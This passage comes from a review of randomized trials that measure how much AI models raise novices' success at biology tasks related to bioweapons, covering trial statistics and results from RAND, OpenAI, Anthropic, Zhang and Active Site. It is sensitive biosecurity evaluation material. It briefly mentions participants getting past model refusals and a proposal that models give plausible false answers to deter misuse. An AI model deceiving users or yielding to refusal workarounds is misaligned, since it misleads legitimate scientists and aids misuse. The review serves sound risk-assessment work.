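| Model that mostly helps weak performers | 50 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 in 30,000 |

The model with no effect on the average makes dangerous plans about 50 times as common, while the model that raises the average makes them rarer. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average can hide harm within a subgroup, and recommends that researchers specify in advance which subgroups they will examine.

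Researchers could compare the best plan from each group, but only if the groups are the same size. If plans score 40 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 will score about 55 and the best of 100 about 65, with no difference in ability. The share of plans that score above a danger level doesn't depend on group size in this way, but researchers must set the level before they see the scores so that they can't pick one that gives the answer they want.

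Gupta and colleagues set a threshold of this general kind for expert-level instruction, requiring only 10 per cent of sampled conversations to reach that level. But they applied it to the model's instruction, not the participants' plans, and had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift.

When a trial records only success or failure, the success rate is already the share of people who met the threshold. Whether to compare average or top performers matters mainly when the trial records scores.

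### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Many researchers aim for 80 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95 per cent, because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They would plan each trial around the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a U of 5 as an example. They keep the usual significance level of 5 per cent, so a model with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant result.

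The paper does not calculate how many people this would take. For success rates, a standard approximation for the number in each group is

n = 13.0 × [H(1 − H) + HA(1 − HA)] ÷ (HA − H)².

The 13.0 is (1.96 + 1.645)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 1.645 to the power. If 5 per cent of people succeed without the model, a fivefold rise takes them to 25 per cent, and

n = 13.0 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 77.

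A doubling takes them only to 10 per cent, and

n = 13.0 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 715.

A quarter of the gain therefore requires more than nine times as many people. The baseline matters just as much:

| Success without the model | People per group to detect a fivefold rise | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 470 | about 3,830 |
| 5% | about 77 | about 715 |
| 10% | about 28 | about 325 |

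These figures are slightly optimistic, because the approximation is rough when successes are few. With an exact test, each group would need closer to 90 people than 77.

Most trials are too small to detect a doubling from a low baseline. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would have about an 86 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent, but only about a 17 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

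A U of 5 is therefore convenient, but it is high for the smallest effect that matters. With 77 people per group, a trial would miss a doubling almost four times out of five, and a government would surely want to know if a model had doubled the number of people able to carry out an attack. None of the finite ratios in Vaccaro and colleagues' own survey of published trials exceeds 2.5.

Scoring every step can reduce the number of people needed, and some of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend it for complex tasks. In the five-step example, a trial would need about 610 people per group to detect the rise in completed projects from 3.1 to 7.8 per cent. If everyone attempts all five steps and researchers count how many each person completes, about 130 per group would be enough if the steps are independent, and more would be needed if the same people tend to succeed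 at all of them. Scoring only one step would not reduce the number, because detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 640 people per group.

Active Site explains its own results similarly. So few people completed all the core tasks that one or two lucky participants could change the outcome, whereas the individual tasks and their sub-steps were more informative. But success on a single step is a less direct measure of whether someone could complete the project.

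### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people for 90 per cent power at the completion rates they expected, but far fewer people succeeded. They later estimated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at the observed baseline is a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The chance was 73 per cent for an odds ratio of 3, which is a rise to about 17 per cent.

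The interval around a result shows which effect sizes the trial can rule out. For the core sequence, the 95 per cent interval for the uplift ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a fivefold rise, but a doubling remains possible.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to run an equivalence test before they claim that a model is safe. Researchers begin by assuming that the model's effect is large enough to matter, where an ordinary test would assume no effect, and they can claim safety only if the data contradict their assumption. To check this, they first set limits for an acceptable effect, then see whether the 90 per cent interval lies entirely within them.

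Suppose researchers decide to treat two groups as equivalent if their success rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people per group, 5 succeed without the model and 6 with it. The difference is 1 percentage point, but its 90 per cent interval runs from about −4 to 6, so the researchers can't claim equivalence. With 1,000 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 3, so they could claim it.

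The limit is a judgement about acceptable risk. The core-sequence result from Hong and colleagues would count as evidence of safety with a limit of U = 5, but not with a limit of U = 2. A company that sets its limit after seeing the data can therefore choose whether the result counts as evidence of safety.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* favors describing how people use AI, without formal tests. This suits a small pilot, which has little chance of detecting an effect anyway. But without an uncertainty interval, readers can't tell whether a large effect is still possible.

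### The cost of false alarms

Trials often measure many outcomes, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. If a model has no effect on any of 20 independent measures, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each measure must be significant at the 0.25 per cent level. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. A trial with 77 people per group and a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent would have about a 72 per cent chance after correcting for 20 tests.

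Vaccaro and colleagues warn that corrections this strict can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results both with and without them. Hong and colleagues made no correction across their individual laboratory tasks, reasoning that each tested a separate skill. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction and also required a material gain both for people starting a plan and for people revising one. If a trial has an independent 80 per cent chance of detecting each gain, it will detect both only 64 per cent of the time. A rule this strict produces few false alarms, but failing to meet it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

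*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about the effects of AI, a tenth of the usual 5 per cent, because early false positives can set bad precedents. This priority is nearly the opposite of Vaccaro and colleagues'. A false alarm could also delay a useful model or lead a company to refuse legitimate questions from biologists, and repeated false alarms would make people less likely to believe later warnings.

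An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 raise success from 5 to 25 per cent and 900 have no effect, with 77 people per group in every trial. The table counts only results that point towards harm:

| Significance level | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 | about 22 |
| 0.5% | about 21 | about 2 |

The stricter 0.5 per cent level prevents about 20 false alarms but misses about 16 additional dangerous models. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a harmless one, as seems likely for weapons that could cause mass casualties, the usual 5 per cent level is better. For milder harms, the stricter level may be preferable. Researchers can also reduce both kinds of error by recruiting more people. A trial with 95 per cent power at the 0.5 per cent level would need about 117 people per group to detect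 the fivefold rise, which is affordable for many written tasks, but about 1,090 per group to detect a doubling.

Both papers recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their outcomes, sample size and analysis before collecting data. This prevents them from trying many analyses and reporting only the most alarming or the most reassuring. Researchers can still change their plans, but the changes are visible. Hong and colleagues, for example, replaced their planned test with one better suited to small numbers, and lowered the standard for success on one core task after the laboratory work ended. They made both changes before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

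## Trials of planning and written biology tasks

Most evidence on biological uplift comes from written-task trials, in which participants write plans or answer questions but do no laboratory work. Trials of models from 2023 found little or no gain, while several trials of models from 2025 and 2026 found large gains. The models improved greatly in between, which may explain the larger gains, but the trials also differed in their participants, tasks, time limits and safeguards.

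### Two trials with models from 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial, in which teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. The attackers in the four invented scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model called A, and one had the internet and a model called B. The main comparison therefore covers 12 of the trial's 15 teams. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

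Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology would therefore get 3 rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

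Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. Teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached 7, the lowest score for a satisfactory plan.

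The 12 published scores give a 95 per cent interval of about −1.2 to 0.8 points for the models' effect. A gain of two or three points is therefore unlikely for teams like these, but the trial could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

It also tested the models with their safeguards on. Model A refused many detailed questions, so most of its teams relied on web searches instead. Model B answered more readily, but its teams lost time checking its answers and getting past refusals. Users' opinions of a model can't replace scoring their work. One team was pleased with model B and said it had obtained the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the 12.

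RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third team knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and its plan got the highest score of all, 5.24. Only four specialists scored that plan, and they never met to discuss it. Discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

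Mouton and colleagues attribute the third team's strong biology score to careful reading of published research, not to the model. They conclude that the choice of team members probably affected the results more than access to a model did. None of the three extra teams had a comparison team without a model, so their scores can't show whether the models helped them.

RAND concluded that these models could not usefully assist with planning a biological attack. Walsh (2024) objects to the broader conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. He thinks it may overstate the results, because the trial tested only whether teams could write a plan.

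OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with much shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating and using a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes.

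Gryphon Scientific, an outside company with biosecurity specialists, wrote the tasks and detailed marking schemes. One of its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. On a similar scale for completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these four gains was statistically significant. GPT-4 had no clear effect on speed, originality or how difficult people found the tasks.

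With 25 people in each half of a group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for such research. OpenAI acknowledges that its trial could detect only very large effects, and describes the result as "at most a mild uplift". On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

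The larger gain for biologists does not show that experts benefit more from a model. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used a version that could refuse. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run trials with written tasks and reported them in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. In the planning trials, novices had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, using either Claude and the internet or the internet alone. Other trials tested people with doctorates on written virology tasks.

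| Model | Task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Drafting a plan | 2.1 in one trial, 1.5 in another |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Virus reconstruction (written) | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Drafting a plan | about 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virus reconstruction (written) | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Written biology protocols | 1.7 |

The two planning figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.1 and 1.5, could differ by chance because the trials were so small. If each trial had nine people per group and scores had a standard deviation of 40 per cent of their group's average, two trials of the same model would produce ratios at least this far apart about one time in five. Differences between the participants or graders could widen the gap. The increase from 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.5 for Opus 4 is smaller, so these two figures alone are weak evidence that Opus 4 helped more.

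In a trial with 33 participants, Anthropic reported average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant gain of 27 percentage points. The ratio of the two scores is about 1.7, compared with 2.5 for the older Opus 4. This doesn't show that the newer model is less helpful, because the participants in the Mythos trial were biologists with doctorates who already did well without AI. Even a perfect score with the model would have given a ratio of only 2.7.

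The virus-reconstruction results are better evidence of progress because they come from the same kind of task. The ratio rose from 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.97 with Opus 4.5. But these samples were also small, and the marking scheme may have changed.

Higher scores did not mean the plans would work. After its early 2025 trial, Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In the Mythos Preview trial, graders still judged no plan fully viable. A plan with one fatal mistake may be much closer to working than a plan with ten, but that depends on which mistakes remain and how easily someone could correct them.

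Anthropic discussed these trials again in a September 2026 account of biological misuse. According to Último Segundo, a Brazilian news site, the company said that people using Opus 4 without its usual safeguards had scored higher and made fewer important errors than people with only the internet. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 after these tests. It also said that in 2026 it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. These cases show that trained scientists make such requests, but not that the requests were malicious or that Claude's answers would have given them much uplift.

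A 2025 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found no gain among people with graduate training in biology. They had to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard, and those with language models did slightly worse than those without, although the difference was not significant. The models' false statements misled some of them. People who knew the particular field might have caught these errors.

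Other developers have published less about how their models affect people. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions a trial with novices but gives no results. In their recent safety documents, OpenAI and Google compare the scores of models working alone to those of human experts on sets of biology questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the experts on a set about correcting failed laboratory procedures, but leading models score far above experts on the best-known virology test.

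### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well a model or person can find out what went wrong in a complicated virology experiment. A beginner might otherwise need an experienced colleague for this practical knowledge.

Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the correct ones. If three of five statements are true, someone who selects only two of the three gets no marks. Random guessing on such a question succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, so scores are much lower than on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

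Experts averaged about 22 per cent, a low score that partly reflects the marking. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues or language models. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists at answering difficult questions quickly. This doesn't show that it could replace a virologist who has weeks to repeat an experiment and can see and handle the materials.

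The test is useful for predicting uplift because troubleshooting is one place where a novice is likely to get stuck. But like other sets of questions, it states the problem, which a novice doing the actual work would first have to notice and describe.

### Eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave the Virology Capabilities Test to novices as part of the broadest written-task trial so far. The trial had eight sets of tasks, including questions on human pathogens, molecular biology and general laboratory skills, three coding tasks and a virology design task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many questions to 13 hours for the design task. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all with their safeguards on.

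After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to just over 17 per cent with them, which is a large gain. The uplift ratio, in the sense used by Vaccaro and colleagues, is therefore about 3.4. The paper's main figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is higher because it is an odds ratio.

People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The table gives results for four of the tasks:

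| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Models helped people with one of the other two coding tasks, but nobody scored any points on the remaining one, with or without AI.

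Only ten people answered the six question sets, and they switched between conditions in a fixed order. Each person answered many questions, which makes the estimate more precise for those ten people, but they can't represent the variety of possible novices. For the coding and design tasks, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned a larger group of people who could program, but only 15 people attempted each task.

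#### Novices, experts and models alone

Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, against the experts' 22.2, and 41.3 per cent on the pathogen questions, against 31.0. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3.

This comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, at least three times as long as the experts. The novices without models gained little from working longer, but experts know what to look up and might have gained more from the extra time. The trial therefore shows that novices with AI can outscore experts who had less time and no AI, but not that AI removes the advantage of expertise.

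The models usually scored higher alone than novices did using them. On molecular biology, the models scored 49.2 per cent and the novices 25.3 per cent, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. On the general laboratory questions, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.7. On the pathogen questions, the novices matched the average model.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8 per cent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and models work well together on less structured problems. But the trial used only 18 of these questions, and this was one of the two sets that some participants found posted in full online. The models alone also answered each question from a single prompt, while the participants had hours and could compare several models.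 These differences could explain much of the novices' lead.

#### How the models helped

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label the participants' notes, with group membership hidden. They estimate that access to AI raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major mistake by 37 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 67. Access had no significant effect on how often people explained their own reasoning. Only 12 per cent of participants, however, named error detection as the models' most useful form of help. More chose explaining concepts or finding information.

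People with models were also more confident, sometimes wrongly. When they said they were completely sure, they averaged about 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for people without models. Someone following a long procedure would therefore often be sure of a wrong step.

Based on the trial, Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but false answers may deter a malicious user better than refusals, which a user can recognise and try to get round. The confidence scores make this believable, but the trial did not test it because it did not assign people to different safeguards. False answers would also mislead students and scientists with legitimate questions and make the model less trustworthy for everyone.

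#### Is 17 per cent too low to matter?

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, criticises the emphasis on the fourfold gain. It argues that 17 per cent accuracy is still low and that only the long virology task was plausibly dangerous enough to trigger safeguards.

The first criticism is partly right. A novice who gets 27.7 per cent of questions right has about a 1 in 600 chance of answering five independent questions of the same difficulty correctly. A project with several such steps would nearly always fail unless the person could notice mistakes and try again.

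But 17 per cent looks worse than it is because the marking was all-or-nothing. For the sets marked this way, the researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and people with models came closer at every point the researchers checked. Experts scored only 22 to 33 per cent on the three sets above, so someone with a low score may still be capable of real work. Some individual tasks also had higher scores than the adjusted average, such as 77.8 per cent on one coding task.

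The second criticism is harder to answer, because on the task that most resembled harmful work, people with models did no better than people without them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having given everyone the key published paper. Participants then had to interpret the paper instead of finding the right source, so a model could help them less. The instructions also left out a section that the marking scheme for the last part relied on, so the researchers had to drop three of that scheme's ten criteria.

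Their explanation is plausible and fits the result of RAND's highest-scoring team, whose biology score was due mainly to published research. If it is right, models help novices most when they struggle to find or understand the literature, and less once they have a good source. But the trial had 15 participants and faulty instructions, so its result is weak evidence either way.

### Comparing the trials

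The main differences between these trials are easier to see side by side:

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Up to 80 hours each | On | 0.22 points lower out of 9 with a model |
| OpenAI, biologists, 2024 | 50 | Up to 5 hours | Off | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| OpenAI, students, 2024 | 50 | Up to 5 hours | On | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
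| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | About 8 to 10 per group | Up to 2 days | Off | 2.5 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Up to 13 hours per task | On | About 5% correct without models, 17% with them |

*Novice Uplift?* attributes the larger gain in the 2026 trial more to generous time limits than to better models. RAND's result counts against this, because its teams had far more time and gained nothing measurable. Safeguards can't fully explain the difference either, because OpenAI's biologists used a model that did not refuse and still gained less than a point, while the novices in the 2026 trial gained a great deal with safeguards on. Better models are probably a large part of the reason, especially since Anthropic found a bigger gain with a newer model on the same kind of virology task.

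The type of task may matter as much, because a question with a fixed answer only requires getting one thing right, while a plan can fail if one part is weak. The much larger study by Gupta and colleagues scored plans and found no material uplift in the biological domain. This doesn't contradict the gains on biology questions, since the study had strict requirements and tested a different model, but it means that assuming those gains carry over to planning is risky.

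The way an answer is written can also bias its grade. OpenAI did not tell its human graders which participants had used GPT-4, but the style of the answers may have revealed it. In the 2026 trial, responses written with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. Graders who associate length and lists with quality may give these responses higher scores even when the content is no better. OpenAI raises a related concern about its completeness scores, because a model writes down many details that a person has found but not bothered to record. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because style does not affect the marking.

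Developers also have a commercial interest in the results of their own trials. OpenAI and Anthropic hired outside specialists to grade the work, which is better than using their own staff, but the companies still chose and paid them. OpenAI ran its final check with its own software. None of this shows that the grades were biased, and Anthropic published results that made its models look more dangerous. An independent group could check for bias by regrading a sample of the answers, if the companies shared them.

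Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise the developers' trials for missing control conditions. The RAND and OpenAI trials had no AI-alone condition, so they can't show whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or the participants failed to get it out of them. When a developer also omits the number of participants, readers can't calculate how much of a reported gain might be due to chance.

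## Trials in the laboratory

Laboratory trials test whether people can act on what a model tells them. The largest, run by Active Site, compared novices with and without access to mid-2025 models over eight weeks. Those with access were not significantly more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, although they got further on nearly every step.

### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site is a research non-profit that measures what frontier AI can do in biology. The 153 participants in its trial came from the Boston area and could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total, between late June and late August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, but on average they scored only about 5 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, against a norm of 100, so they may have learned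 faster than novices in general.

The five tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began with a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the remaining task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

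Hong and colleagues gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they can't explain the lack of a clear gain. Participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Coordinators mixed the two groups' samples before passing them on, so the staff who assessed them did not know which group had made each one.

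### The main result

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The uplift difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

The result is strong evidence against the gain of 21.6 points that Hong and colleagues had planned for, but it does not rule out the corresponding ratio of 2.1, which is still inside the interval. Both are possible because so few people succeeded without models that doubling their number would have added less than 7 points.

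The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could have enabled a large share of such novices to do this work in eight weeks. It does not show whether the models doubled the small share who could do it, had no effect, or made success less likely.

### Single tasks and steps

People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The table also includes the halfway standards that Hong and colleagues set in advance for four of them:

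| Task | Halfway standard: internet only | Halfway standard: with models | Completed: internet only | Completed: with models | Uplift ratio for completion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | – | – | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 64% | 75% | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 24% | 29% | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 13% | 13% | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
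| Measuring RNA | 9% | 18% | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. More people with models completed virus production than reached its halfway standard, because the halfway and completion standards measured different things.

Growing cells was the task that came closest to a significant gain (P = 0.059). That P value is for a benefit from the models only, and testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double it. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62 per cent of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and the result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tasks, which requires a P value below 0.01.

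The models may also have saved time. Half the model group had grown cells to the required standard after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for half the comparison group. When people who never succeeded were counted as taking the whole study, the model group was about six days faster on average. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts with models and four without.

In the model group, 14 people produced the virus, 12 assembled the DNA, and 4 completed all three core tasks. In the comparison group, 9 produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and 5 completed all three. The model group had more total successes on the two hardest tasks, virus production and DNA assembly (26 against 23), but one fewer person completed all three. If two more people in the model group had completed all three, it would have finished ahead on that measure.

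Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17 steps. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few extra people who persisted would therefore put their group ahead at every step. A statistical model that allows for this order gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further.

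If the trial had lasted longer than eight weeks, the participants who had got further might have finished, but those without models might also have caught up.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all five tasks in the Bayesian analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. For the core sequence, the Bayesian estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), and Active Site quotes this range in its summary. These estimates suggest a modest benefit, but all the intervals include 1, which would mean no benefit.

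### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for the core sequence:

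| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio of the two medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, though the comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices. Their medians implied a ratio of 1.3, which was lower than the superforecasters' ratio and close to the later Bayesian estimate.

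The trial's planners had also overestimated how well participants would do, mostly at assembling the DNA and producing the virus. In the comparison group, fewer than a third as many people completed each of these tasks as the planners had expected. One of the trial's authors points out, in an account published by METR, that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement and that later trials now have a baseline.

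Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. One trial with few successes probably did not justify a larger change.

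The same forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7 per cent of people with models would complete the core sequence in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had overestimated models in the first trial and may since have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expect.

### How participants used the models

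People with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day and searched the web less than the comparison group. Some participants generated almost no text with the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write).

Hong and colleagues report that 40 per cent of people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong in an experiment. The true share may be lower because the count excludes images sent to Claude, which produced about a quarter of all tokens.

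Neither heavier use of the models nor more images predicted success at growing cells, so these results don't support the idea that the trial would have found more uplift if people had used the models more fully. They don't show that the models were useless either, since people who are struggling may ask more questions than people who are doing well. To learn whether better use increases uplift, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by training half of the model group to troubleshoot with photographs.

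General reasoning ability predicted success at growing cells better than prior experience with biology or language models did. Models did not clearly help any type of participant more than another, but the trial was so small that it could only have detected large differences.

Participants with models also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them. They could get clear instructions for growing cells, but struggled to get good advice on assembling DNA, which required the models to analyse genetic sequences. For the DNA task, they asked for their first materials sooner than participants without models, but didn't ask for the right materials any sooner.

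### Why benchmark scores did not carry over

Hong and colleagues chose the models in the trial partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks. They suggest two explanations for the gap between those scores and the laboratory results. Novices, unlike the experts who write benchmark questions, may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Four hours of training also may not have taught them to use a model as effectively as possible.

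Some benchmark developers acknowledge this limit. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan DNA assembly in response to a single fixed request. Its developers caution that scientists usually go back and forth with a model, and that the benchmark does not measure whether models improve laboratory results.

#### Tacit knowledge

A popular explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades and were never the main obstacle. Biologists learn by failing repeatedly while working beside someone more experienced. A student can need more than 50 attempts even to move a small amount of liquid correctly, and a beginner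 who damages a sample may never find out why.

Olvera gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists. It tried to spread anthrax from a rooftop but harmed nobody, which Olvera attributes to the specialists' lack of experience with the particular steps involved. If such inexperience is the usual obstacle, a model that only gives advice can't do much to remove it.

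Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

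As evidence, Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual synthetic biology competition. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of these people had teachers, equipment and colleagues. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no teachers.

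The trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Nearly four in five people without models learned to measure liquids accurately, and those who succeeded typically needed eight attempts, not 50. More than half grew cells to the required standard, which requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy. But measuring dye is easier than handling fragile biological material, and success rates on the other tasks were low, so the sequence as a whole was still very hard.

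The trial's results also don't fit well with the idea that models help with thinking but not with hands-on work. Its planners expected models to add 27 percentage points to success at assembling DNA, which has a large computational part, and only 5 points to success at growing cells. The actual differences were −3 and 14 points. Neither was statistically significant, but if tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, models should have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

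#### Wrong advice

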